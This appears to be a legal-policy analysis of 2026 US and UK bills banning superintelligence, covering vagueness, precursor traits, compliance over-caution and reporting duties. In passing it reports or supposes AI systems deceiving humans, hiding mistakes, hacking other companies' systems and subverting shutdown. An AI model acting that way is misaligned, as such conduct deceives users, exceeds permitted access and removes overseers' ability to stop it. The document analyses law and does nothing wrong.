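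Judges often prefer narrowing an unclear law to striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a fraud law protecting an "intangible right of honest services" covered only bribes and kickbacks.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) is a closer parallel to a ban on catastrophic technology. Carol Anne Bond put irritating chemicals on the doorknob, car and mailbox of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Seven years after her arrest, the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover her conduct, mainly because the states normally deal with local crimes of that kind. A court might well find that a broad ban did not cover a harmless AI project either, but few research groups could survive a seven-year wait for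 the ruling.

### The European test

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments from punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they did them. The European Court of Human Rights interprets this to mean that people must be able to foresee, with a lawyer's help if necessary, which acts would make them criminally liable.

This test is not very demanding when a law applies to professionals. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C that French courts treated as medicines, which only pharmacists could sell. He argued that the definition of a medicine was too vague. The European Court ruled against him, partly because it expected people in business to take special care over the legal risks of their work. It would probably reject the same argument from an AI company.

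But governments do sometimes lose. Estonian courts convicted a privatisation official of causing "significant damage", partly because he had put state property at risk. In *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights decided that he couldn't have foreseen such a broad interpretation.

British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for breaching the Convention. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires them to interpret legislation compatibly with it where possible. If that is not possible, the higher courts may declare the legislation incompatible, but it remains in force until Parliament or ministers change it. Courts would therefore be more likely to narrow a vague British ban than to remove it.

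A ban could pass the American and European tests and still deter a lot of lawful work. A company may be able to foresee its legal risk with a lawyer's help, and then drop a project because of that risk.

### A standard from the legislature and rules from an agency

A legislature can also state a standard and have an agency fill in the rules. American drug law works like this. Congress set general criteria for controlling dangerous drugs, and the executive branch adds particular substances to a list. The usual procedure took six to twelve months, which gave chemists time to sell slightly altered versions of banned drugs. So in 1984 Congress allowed officials to list a drug temporarily, and more quickly, to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), even though listing a drug makes selling it a crime.

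Two years after it created the temporary power, Congress also extended the law to unlisted drugs that were "substantially similar" to the most tightly controlled ones. This was the law at issue in *McFadden*. A ban on superintelligence could combine rules and a standard in the same way. An agency would list the forbidden kinds of AI work, and a standard would cover dangerous new methods not yet on the list.

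The agency could employ engineers and revise its list more often than a legislature could amend a statute. Most researchers would only need to read the list, but those whose work is close to something on it would still have to guess how a court would apply the standard.

American agencies also have less freedom to interpret vague laws than they used to. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is unclear. Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term, but it would be wise to do so expressly. Otherwise a laboratory might follow the agency's definition for years before a court rejects that definition.

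The agency also needs time to write its rules. If the ban takes effect immediately, laboratories will face the full penalties under the general standard alone until the agency finishes. The promise of rules gives them a further reason to postpone work, and they will wait longer if the agency misses its deadline.

The legislature could instead delay the ban until the rules are ready. This would protect lawful projects, but companies racing to build superintelligence would know how long they had left. Or it could start with a narrow ban on the clearest cases and extend it as the agency publishes more rules. Legislators who believe superintelligence is close may find a narrow ban hard to accept, because some of the projects that worry them most would be among the unclear cases it does not yet cover.

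## What the American and British bills of 2026 would cover

The two bills of September 2026 each combine a standard, which is a general definition of superintelligence, with something closer to a list of rules, which restricts *precursors*. Precursors are capabilities, resources or research aims that could lead to superintelligence, and restricting them would stop developers well before they built it. For most laboratories the precursors matter more than the definition, because a project can involve one of them and still be far from superintelligence.

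### How the American bill defines superintelligence

The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September covered systems that match people across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced on 23 September covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill's definition is narrower because a system must outperform people rather than match them, and "most" is more demanding than "a broad range".

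A model that excels only at chemistry clearly falls outside this definition. General-purpose systems are harder to classify because there is no agreed list of cognitive tasks, so nobody can say when a system has mastered more than half of them. The answer would be different for a list made up mostly of office work than for one that included soothing a toddler and diagnosing a faulty boiler.

"Human cognitive performance" could also mean the performance of an average adult or of a top specialist. If an average adult scores 30% on a law exam, a good lawyer 90% and an AI system 70%, the system outperforms the average adult but not the lawyer. The 2025 Statement avoids this ambiguity by requiring AI to outperform *all* humans. Ball's mathematical research system would beat the best specialists in several fields, but whether those fields amount to most domains depends on who lists the domains.

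The summary of 3 September also covered systems that people could "easily" modify to reach the required level. Press accounts of the introduced bill don't mention this wording. The wording would matter a lot for *open models*, which anyone can download and retrain, because a company that released one would have to predict what strangers could turn it into.

The other half of the bill's definition, which involves no comparison with people, covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Few researchers would object to banning such a system, but it is hard to tell whether a system has that ability, because nobody can safely let it try. A jury would have to imagine the attempt, which is close to what the Supreme Court objected to in *Johnson*.

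### Six traits, any one of which is enough

A second prohibition in the bill reaches much further. It concerns any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. According to Reason, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and a company deploys a system even if only its own staff use it. Reason and Roll Call between them name five of the six:

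- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means giving people help they would otherwise lack
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

The remaining trait may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office gave as an example of a dangerous ability when it announced the ban.

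Hacking is fairly easy to test for, because someone can set up a protected computer and see whether the system breaks in. Deception is much vaguer. A chatbot that bluffs at poker deceives its opponent, and almost any chatbot will write a convincing lie for a character in a story. The drafters presumably meant systems that mislead people for their own purposes, but a researcher can't safely rely on that reading when the penalty is prison.

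Self-modification is no clearer. A spam filter that retrains itself every night changes how it works, and in a sense so does a phone keyboard that learns its owner's slang. Stan describes this trait only as a warning sign, which is much milder than a ban.

The words "could lead to" might also extend the prohibition beyond the six listed traits, since better memory or stronger mathematical reasoning could lead to superintelligence too. Schlangen reads the prohibition as applying only to those six, and if courts agreed, the phrase would do little harm. But a prosecutor could still use it to argue for a seventh.

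The acts a bill bans matter as much as the traits it uses to define a banned system. A ban on *possessing* a system applies to a student who has downloaded one. A ban on *funding* one exposes investors themselves to punishment, whereas an ordinary fine on the laboratory can cost them only what they invested. A venture capital firm that invests directly in an AI laboratory clearly funds its systems, but it is less obvious whether a pension fund does so by buying the laboratory's shares from another investor.

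### Whether the bill already covers today's models

Schlangen argues from two of these traits that the bill would cover today's leading models. Besides the sponsors' remark about automated research, Reason quotes their statement that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers".

Recent measurements support the remark about research. In November 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks. Reason reports that the rate was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused more than half of the increase, the rate without AI's contribution would be below 1.5, so AI has made progress more than a third faster.

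People could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Schlangen accepts this, but points out that the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, with no qualifier like "greatly" to argue over. But a company could still argue that a model which writes code and runs experiments automates parts of AI research and not the whole process, just as a dishwasher automates the washing-up but not housework.

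The hacking trait is much harder to dispute. When it announced the bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI hacked into other companies' systems. A model that has broken into a company's computers plainly has the capacity to do so. So Schlangen seems right that the bill would outlaw leading models already in use, even if the argument about automated research fails.

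The sponsors may not regard this as a mistake. They think companies are already losing control of their systems. Cappelletti reports that several people at leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff. If the sponsors meant to take these models out of use, losing the models' dangerous abilities isn't spillover. But people also use these models to write accounting software and summarise medical papers. Casar is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't want to lose those uses.

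### The American pause and penalties

A separate part of the bill would pause work on advanced AI, whatever traits it has. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 calculations. A company that trains a model from scratch can check its own records to see whether the model meets that threshold. It is less clear how the rule applies to a small group that downloads a model above the threshold and trains it a little more, because the group has done almost none of the calculations itself.

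The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Nobody could predict that date, because it would depend on how quickly Congress funded the department and the department hired staff. A president who disliked the law could also leave posts empty. A company that expected the department to open within a year or two would have the reason Bernanke describes to postpone irreversible investment.

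After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. A company would have to wait for approval, but would then know that it could proceed.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company. In their summary, they compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison fits someone trying to build a superintelligence but poorly fits a student with a downloaded model, though the same ban on possession could apply to both.

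### How the British bill defines superintelligence

ControlAI published its bill on 7 September, the day before Sobel was due to present it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The group had put out an earlier draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in detail from the version before Parliament. The draft's definition doesn't mention intelligence.

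Under clause 3, an AI system is a superintelligence if it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities as they do their jobs, and can therefore seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom. The clause lists those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

This definition avoids the problem of counting cognitive tasks. Ball's mathematical system could surpass every living scientist and still be legal, as long as it could not overpower or outwit the state. The definition is also closer to campaigners' fear of losing control.

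The test does cover some things that nobody would ordinarily call superintelligent. A computer virus that adapted to each network it entered and shut down police communications across the country might qualify, though few people would object to banning it. A more awkward problem is that the test depends on the state's defences as well as on the AI. A model might be able to disable a badly protected government network in March but not in June, after officials have repaired it. The model's legal status would change even though the model had not, and its developer probably wouldn't know about the repair because governments keep such weaknesses secret.

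### Precursor skills and automated research

The British draft has three kinds of precursor. The government would only monitor the first kind, resources such as computing power. The other two, an AI system's skills and people's research aims, can lead to prosecution.

Clause 5 requires the home secretary to specify four skills in regulations:

| Skill | What the system can do independently |
|---|---|
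| Cybersecurity attack | Gain unauthorised access to computer systems or networks |
| Human manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into doing things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm |
| Acquiring financial resources | Obtain or control enough money, credit or business income to acquire services, staff or equipment |
| Developing high-risk technology | Design, make, modify or procure technology that poses a substantial risk to public safety or national security |

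The word "independently" excludes many ordinary tools. A system has a skill independently only if it can use the skill while people contribute nothing important, such as when they just approve whatever it suggests or carry out its instructions. A program that helps an accountant plan a client's investments would therefore not be covered.

Even so, the last two skills are very broad. An AI agent that ran a small online shop and used the income to rent its own server would be acquiring financial resources. The examples of high-risk technology include vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm". Read literally, they could cover an AI agent that buys delivery vans for a firm. A court might first require that the vans pose a substantial risk, but that reading is harder to defend because the draft lists vehicles alongside nuclear weapons.

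The British bill defines manipulation more narrowly than the American phrase "deceive humans". It requires serious physical, material or psychological harm, or a threat to public safety, public health or national security, so it would not cover the poker-playing chatbot. It also excludes cases where the system merely persuades people to express an opinion that human rights law protects.

The draft calls a restricted research aim an "accelerant". Clause 6 requires the home secretary to specify automated AI research and development as an accelerant. This means trying to get AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". Examples include choosing hypotheses, designing training methods, producing training data, managing whole projects, and designing or making hardware intended mainly for AI.

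Material autonomy means that the AI decides or influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and that no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory can therefore let AI do much of the work if a person signs off on each stage in advance. The draft doesn't define a "material stage". If an agent runs 300 experiments over a weekend, a stage might be one experiment, a batch of fifty or the whole weekend.

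Ministers could add more skills and accelerants to the list later, with Parliament's approval. A company that checked the list before starting a three-year project would have no guarantee that the list would stay the same.

### How lawful aims become a serious offence

Clause 7 of the ControlAI draft makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to facilitate its development. This could cover a laboratory with other aims, because the next subsection treats any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence. It treats automated AI research the same way.

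A company might train an AI to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that the clients can fix the weaknesses. The training deliberately makes the system much better at breaking in by itself. Under the draft, this counts as an activity designed to facilitate superintelligence, even if nobody at the company wants to build it.

The draft would not let the company defend itself by showing that it meant to do good or that its work followed a voluntary code of practice. It also rules out the defence that the activities "were an adjunct to research for other purposes". That exclusion seems aimed at laboratories that might disguise dangerous work as something else, but it would equally affect a laboratory that was telling the truth. Individuals have a separate defence if they could not reasonably have known what they were taking part in, but that wouldn't help people who knew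 what they were training the system to do.

Clause 7 also covers recklessness, which matters more for companies that improve a precursor skill by accident. A better coding assistant will often be better at hacking too, because both require an understanding of software. If work is materially connected with an improvement in a precursor skill, clause 8 presumes a substantial risk that it would facilitate superintelligence. The argument in court would then be about whether the company gave the risk due consideration and acted as a reasonable company with the same knowledge would have.

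Under this test, unlike the usual American one, an engineer who never thought about the risk could still be reckless. The British draft therefore protects honest but inattentive people less, and probably gives them more reason to consult a lawyer.

The maximum sentence for an individual is life in prison. For an organisation it is a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A start-up with revenue of £2 million could therefore be fined nine times its annual revenue, and a university with an income of £1 billion could be fined £100 million. After a conviction the court must also confiscate relevant models, data, code and equipment, and normally destroy them.

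Judges would have to consider how senior the offender was and what they had done to reduce the danger, so a junior programmer is unlikely to get a life sentence. But the penalties in a statute affect people before any case reaches a judge. Someone considering a job at the network-testing company will probably remember "life in prison" better than the list of sentencing factors.

A lawful project could also have to stop. Clause 29 lets the home secretary issue an emergency direction if a precursor skill is approaching a level that threatens national security, whether or not the developer has broken any rule. The direction can last six months, and the home secretary can renew it. The home secretary must consider its effect on lawful work and whether a less drastic measure would be enough. Investors would still have to allow for a stoppage that the company could not prevent by obeying the law.

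The British draft applies only where a substantial part of the work is done in the United Kingdom. A multinational company could move a project of uncertain legality abroad, but a British university would find that much harder.

### The duty to justify precautions

Clause 13 of the ControlAI draft addresses overbreadth by requiring the home secretary to set out precautions that AI developers must take to avoid material improvements in precursor skills. These must include filtering training data and making sure that training doesn't reward the skills. Developers would also have to identify and manage other abilities that could carry over to those skills, as coding can carry over to hacking.

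The draft's definition of an AI system covers anything that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. Crop-disease software probably fits this definition, so its makers could still have to take precautions even though the ban would not apply to them. The burden of those precautions must be proportionate to the risk that the developer's work will improve a precursor skill, so software that analyses photographs of wheat should require very little paperwork.

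Before making these regulations, the home secretary must give Parliament a written assessment of the threats, how each precaution would reduce them, and why the precautions are adequate. The assessment must also give evidence or reasoning that the precautions restrict activities no more than the threats require. The home secretary must review the assessment at least every six months.

This duty would make it harder to impose a precaution merely because it sounded safe, but it applies to the precautions and not to the offences. The home secretary would never have to show that imprisoning people for training a network-testing system was proportionate, because Parliament would already have decided that in clause 7.

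The precautions don't give developers certainty either. Regulations may include numerical thresholds for a material improvement, but a result under the threshold is only evidence that an improvement isn't material. The test is whether an expert would see a meaningful increase in the system's ability. The draft does require courts to use the evidence reasonably available at the time, which offers some protection against hindsight.

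The draft also has some ordinary mistakes. For example, clause 13(9) makes it an offence to ignore the precautions, but the penalty clause refers to 13(7), which is about the minister's reviews. Parliament would presumably correct this.

### Six projects

The table shows how both bills would apply to six projects. It uses the five traits listed in press accounts of the American bill and assumes that the home secretary has made the regulations the British draft requires. One project is in *alignment research*, which is work on making AI systems reliably do what people want.

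| Project | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| An alignment group retrains an open model that misleads users to hide its mistakes, hoping to make it honest | **Clearly covered.** The group possesses a system with the capacity to deceive humans | **Clearly free.** The work is not meant to improve a precursor skill, and people direct it (clauses 5 to 7) |
| A university's AI agent plans, runs and analyses experiments on small AI models, and students approve its plan every Monday | **Clearly covered.** The agent can automate AI research | **Unclear.** A weekly plan may not count as approval before "each material stage" (clause 6) |
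| A drug-discovery model proposes molecules, and chemists choose which ones to make | **Unclear.** The model might "uplift" the design of chemical weapons | **Clearly free.** The model does not act independently (clause 5) |
| AI software designs an AI chip from specification to finished layout, and engineers check only the result | **Unclear.** Chip design may or may not be AI research and development | **Clearly covered.** Automated AI research includes designing AI hardware (clause 6) |
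| A cyber-defence start-up trains a model to break into clients' networks with their permission | **Clearly covered.** The model has the capacity to hack into computers | **Clearly covered.** The start-up deliberately improves a precursor skill (clauses 5 and 7) |
| A mathematician uses a system that does nothing but prove theorems | **Clearly free.** The system is too narrow and has none of the five traits | **Clearly free.** Proving theorems is not a precursor skill (clause 5) |

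Small changes to a project can change whether a bill covers it. If the mathematician used a leading general-purpose model instead, the American bill would probably cover the model because of its other abilities. If the drug-discovery model ran its own robotic laboratory, the chemists would no longer be directing it, and it would be unclear whether the British draft covered it. Alignment researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave to study the fault. If they taught one to talk people into harming themselves, the British draft would cover that work too, and their reasons would be no defence.

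The bills differ most in how they would treat the alignment group and the university. The American bill applies to systems based on what they can do, so the university couldn't make its agent lawful by supervising it more closely. The British draft's rule on automated research depends on how people use the system, so the university could comply by having a student approve every experiment, though this would be slow. British chip designers could likewise add approvals during the design process.

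Only three of the twelve answers are unclear, and five are clear prohibitions. Six invented projects can't show how often each problem would arise in practice, but they suggest that critics who complain mainly about vagueness are missing a good part of the loss. Both bills clearly prohibit the start-up's work, so better guidance would not help it or clients such as hospitals that wanted to find their weaknesses before criminals did.

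Guidance could help with the drug-discovery model. Software that predicts which molecules are poisonous, so that chemists can avoid them, could also help someone looking for a poison, and almost any good chemistry model gives some help of this kind. If a regulator published a test for how much help counts as "uplift", many companies would know that they were legally safe. A short note on whether AI research includes chip design would also answer the American chip designer's question, though the designer might not like the answer.

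### A narrower bill against self-improving AI

Casar's "skinny bill" would drop most of this. Early in November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, short for recursive self-improvement. In the podcast interview that Reason describes, he said he wanted to restrict it until people had better control of the situation, which sounds more like a conditional ban than the permanent one in the September bill.

The September bill, which Casar offered as a guide, mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. The closest it comes is the first precursor trait, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A skinny bill that copied only this trait would allow the drug-discovery model. It would also allow the cyber-defence start-up's hacking system, unless that system could do AI research. The alignment group's model would be legal if it was too weak to do research. The university's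 agent would remain illegal, and the chip designer would still not know whether its work was legal.

The narrower bill could also outlaw the leading general-purpose models if courts accepted Schlangen's reading of "automate". A model that can do AI research can usually also write a payroll program or check a translation, and a ban based on what the model can do would end those uses too. Congress could instead ban letting AI run AI research without human approval, roughly as the British draft does. Companies could then keep selling the models for other work, but inspectors would have to find out what the models were doing in the laboratory.

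## Why universities, firms and cloud providers go further than the law requires

Most researchers would learn what a ban on superintelligence allowed from a compliance office, a company lawyer or the terms of a grant, without ever reading the ban itself. The people who write those instructions have their own reasons to be careful.

### Blame for a violation, no credit for a discovery

In Calfee and Craswell's model, one person weighs the benefit of an activity against the expected penalty. In a large organisation, several people share that decision, and some of them face only the penalty. If a university's compliance officer approves a project that turns out to be illegal, the officer may lose their job. If the project leads to a new drug, the officer will get little or no credit. The officer's benefit, B(x), is therefore close to zero, so the officer does best by keeping the chance of a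 penalty as low as possible.

Insurers and funders have similar incentives. An insurer that covers a laboratory's legal costs pays out if prosecutors investigate, but earns nothing extra if the laboratory cures a disease. A charity with hundreds of applicants loses little by funding a safe project instead of a doubtful one.

The British draft would add a personal risk. Under clause 22 of ControlAI's text, anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence counts as having committed it too, which might include an officer who approved an illegal project. To use the clause's defence, the officer would have to prove that they did not intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An officer who noticed the legal doubt and approved the project anyway would find it hard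 to prove that they could not have known, so refusing the project would be safer.

Senior managers care about discoveries, grants and profits, and they can overrule a cautious compliance officer. The chief executive of a leading AI company would probably not let the legal department cancel its main model. A vice-chancellor is much less likely to step in for a two-person computer science project, so small academic projects have the least protection from such caution.

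### One doubtful project

Under the British draft, the university group's AI agent would need a person's approval before each "material stage" of its research, a term which the draft does not define. If the agent ran 300 experiments a week and each approval took five minutes, approving every experiment would take 25 hours a week.

The researcher takes the clause to mean that a batch of fifty experiments is a stage, which requires six approvals a week and half an hour's work. The export-control office, which handles the university's other security rules, isn't sure and asks for batches of ten, which raises the time to two and a half hours a week. The university's lawyer says that no court has interpreted the phrase and that the only safe reading is that every experiment is a stage, so approvals now take 25 hours a week.

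The researcher might still find a student willing to do the work. But the funder then asks the university to certify that the grant will not support automated AI research, and the lawyer won't sign because the answer depends on the same untested phrase. The project ends even though nobody has concluded that it was illegal.

Reviewers who are each only a little too careful can together stop many lawful projects. If the office, the lawyer and the funder each stop one in five lawful but doubtful projects, and they decide independently, 49% of those projects never start. Real reviewers often worry about the same projects, so the true figure would be lower.

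### Export controls on campus

American universities already deal with a law of this kind. Under US export controls, if a professor in Boston explains controlled technology to a student from Iran, that counts as a *deemed export* to Iran, and the professor may need a licence.

The *fundamental research exclusion* exempts most university science from these rules, as long as the researchers intend to publish their results and are free to do so. A university loses the exclusion if, for example, it lets a sponsor decide what the researchers may publish. It may then have to check the nationality of everyone in the laboratory. The exclusion also doesn't cover confidential designs that a laboratory has borrowed from a company. An administrator may find it easier to keep a foreign student out of the laboratory than to work out which documents the student may see.

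In February 2015 the University of Massachusetts Amherst went further and stopped admitting Iranians to whole programmes. *U. Mass. Will Not Admit Iranian Students to Schools of Engineering* (Robin, 2015) quotes the announcement, which covered chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering, physics, chemistry, microbiology and polymer science. The university said it had to comply with American sanctions.

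The State Department disagreed. An official said that US law did not stop qualified Iranians from coming to study science and engineering, and the department said its policy had not changed recently, according to East Idaho News' *UMass Amherst Reverses Controversial Ban on Iranian Students in Engineering, Sciences* (2015). The university consulted the department and private lawyers and dropped the ban within two weeks, as Talking Points Memo's *UMass Reverses Ban Prohibiting Iranian Students From Entering Engineering, Science Programs* reports. The Belfer Center's *Don't Ban Students Based on Nationality* notes that a less restrictive policy replaced the ban.

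This was a clear case of over-compliance, but a rare one. An advocacy group told reporters that it knew of only one other university with a similar ban, Virginia Commonwealth, and that ban was narrower. Hundreds of American universities were bound by the same sanctions and apparently kept admitting Iranians.

Universities can also do far less than the law requires. Since 1986 they have had to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more, but many failed to for decades. After the Department of Education began investigating in 2019, universities disclosed $6.5 billion they had not reported before. The rule was fairly clear, but until then the government had hardly enforced it. A ban on superintelligence that carried long prison sentences would probably frighten administrators more than a reporting rule did, but the fear would probably fade if nobody was prosecuted.

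Universities can also win praise for being cautious. WBOI's *Congressional report cites Purdue in push for tighter limits on Chinese students* (2025) describes a congressional report that called Purdue University, in Indiana, a model for research security. A House committee had earlier asked Purdue and five other universities for details about the Chinese nationals on their campuses.

In March 2026 Purdue denied that it had banned applicants from what the US government calls "countries of concern". Purdue University's *Clarification on admissions in light of recent misreporting in certain media* (2026) says that applicants abroad need vetting before they receive an offer if they are subject to those countries' national security laws, come from institutions on American sanctions or entity lists, and want to study sensitive technologies. Such checks may be sensible, and the denial doesn't show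 how many good applicants they keep out. But a university that is praised in Congress for its caution has little reason to check whether it is being too cautious.

### Huawei's peer reviewers

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added the Chinese technology company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, which restricts what others may supply to them. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional body that publishes many of the leading computing journals, had to decide how the listing affected Huawei's engineers.

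In its first guidance, on 22 May, IEEE (2019) warned that even an email or a conversation could count as an export, and that violations could lead to prison. It barred people on the list from seeing papers it had not yet accepted, so they could review a paper only after its acceptance, when peer review is normally over. They also could not order an IEEE coffee mug from the United States. TechSpot's *IEEE bans Huawei employees from peer-reviewing and editing papers* quotes a message warning journal editors of "severe legal implications" if they kept using Huawei reviewers.

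The regulations exempted information shared at open conferences, but peer review is confidential, so IEEE had some reason to doubt that it was exempt too. Still, IEEE (2019) replaced the guidance eleven days later. The new version distinguished Huawei from its employees and let them edit and review papers again.

The US government had told IEEE that export controls did not apply to its publishing, according to the South China Morning Post, which also reports a strong backlash from Chinese scientists. The China Computer Federation had said it would suspend its dealings with IEEE. Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees* quotes IEEE as saying that it had started with the stricter policy only to protect its volunteers and members.

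In both the Massachusetts and Huawei cases, official guidance removed most of the excess caution within a fortnight. But both bans were public and angered many people, and officials could say what the law meant. When a department quietly drops one student's project, few people outside it find out, so nobody asks the government whether the department was right. Even if someone did ask, officials might not know the answer in the first months of a ban on superintelligence.

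### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. Many of its academic cases were about paperwork, especially failure to disclose links with Chinese institutions in federal grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen.

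One of them was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Their paper later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

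| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wish to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who have held one) | 45% |
| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |

The researchers also asked the 445 people who intended to avoid federal grants why. Of these, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% worried that working with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. The fear of mistakes fits the economic models well, because an honest scientist can't be sure of remembering every foreign lecture or advisory post, and one omission might lead to a criminal investigation.

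These percentages probably overstate the effect. The survey was not a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that worried people may have been more likely to take part and to give gloomy answers. Two similar surveys had much the same results, but could share the problem. People also feared things other than the law. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% chose government investigations and 65% chose anti-Asian hate and violence. Many people who wish to avoid grants will still apply for them, because they can't run a laboratory without the money.

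The survey is also weaker evidence about institutions than about individuals. Scientists' fears significantly predicted whether they wanted to avoid grants or leave the country, but their opinions of their university's leaders did not. Universities may have made those fears worse, but this survey doesn't show that they did.

A related campaign did go through universities. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began contacting them about scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known cases involved at least 93 institutions and 214 scientists. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigations. A university that depends on NIH grants has a strong reason to satisfy the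 agency, even if doing so ends a professor's career.

Jia and colleagues measured a fall in citations and also interviewed 12 scientists. Several were less willing to start new projects with colleagues in China and had moved to other topics, even though collaborating with China was still legal.

### Cloud providers as informants

Few university groups own enough computers for serious AI research, so they rent them. Clause 12 of ControlAI's draft would make the companies that rent out this computing power help enforce the British ban. The home secretary could designate any of them as a regulated provider, starting with the biggest. A regulated provider would have to send regular returns to the government and keep a register of its customers, recording how much computing power each one received and, as far as the provider knew, what it was for.

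A second duty requires every provider, designated or not, to tell the home secretary if it "knows or suspects" that someone is using its computers in connection with an offence under the act. Those offences include failing to take the required precautions, so providers would have to look out for much more than attempts to build a superintelligence. A university that lets its researchers share a cluster of AI chips might count as a provider, and its computing department would then have to report colleagues it suspected.

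A provider that fails to report without a reasonable excuse faces a civil penalty, which must be proportionate. The draft sets no penalty for honestly reporting an innocent customer. Banks have worked under a similar arrangement for decades, with a legal duty to report transactions that might be money laundering.

### When reports stop being useful

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a bank that can be fined for staying silent but not for raising a false alarm. The same reasoning applies to a cloud provider.

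Suppose ten of a provider's 1,000 customers are breaking the law. The provider runs a check that flags nine of them, but also flags 99 of the 990 honest customers. If it reports only the customers it flagged, one report in twelve is correct. That helps investigators narrow their search, since only one in a hundred of all the customers is an offender.

Each report costs the provider £100 in staff time. If it fails to report an offender, there is a 10% chance that the authorities will find out and fine it. One of the 892 customers it has not flagged is an offender, so the expected fine for not reporting any one of them is 1/892 × 10% of the full fine. If the full fine is above £892,000, the expected fine is more than the £100 cost of a report, and it is cheaper to report everybody. The government then receives 1,000 reports, which are no more informative than a list of the provider's customers.

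A less accurate check makes the right fine harder to choose:

| | Good check | Poor check |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders it flags | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Honest customers it flags | 99 of 990 | 396 of 990 |
| Fine above which the provider reports flagged customers | £12,000 | £67,000 |
| Fine above which it reports everybody | £892,000 | £149,500 |

A fine of £500,000 produces useful reports with the good check, but makes the provider report everyone with the poor one. Cloud providers would probably start with a poor check, because nobody has ever been convicted of illegally developing superintelligence, whereas banks have many past cases of money laundering to learn from. Cloud providers also often can't see what their customers are computing. But the draft requires the home secretary to publish guidance on what should make a provider suspicious, and good guidance would improve the check.

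Takáts also concludes that fines for failing to report should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. Governments investigate serious crimes harder, so a bank that fails to report one is already more likely to be caught. In the example with the good check, if the chance of discovery rises from 10% to 50%, the provider starts reporting everybody when the fine reaches £178,400 instead of £892,000. A government that feared extinction would be tempted to increase both the investigations and the fines.

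American banking data loosely fit the theory. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The annual number of reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell, although estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant. The agency that receives the reports complained that banks were filing them to protect themselves, whether or not the transactions were suspicious. One bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. But prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as moving staff to terrorism after 2001, and nobody can accurately measure crime that is kept secret.

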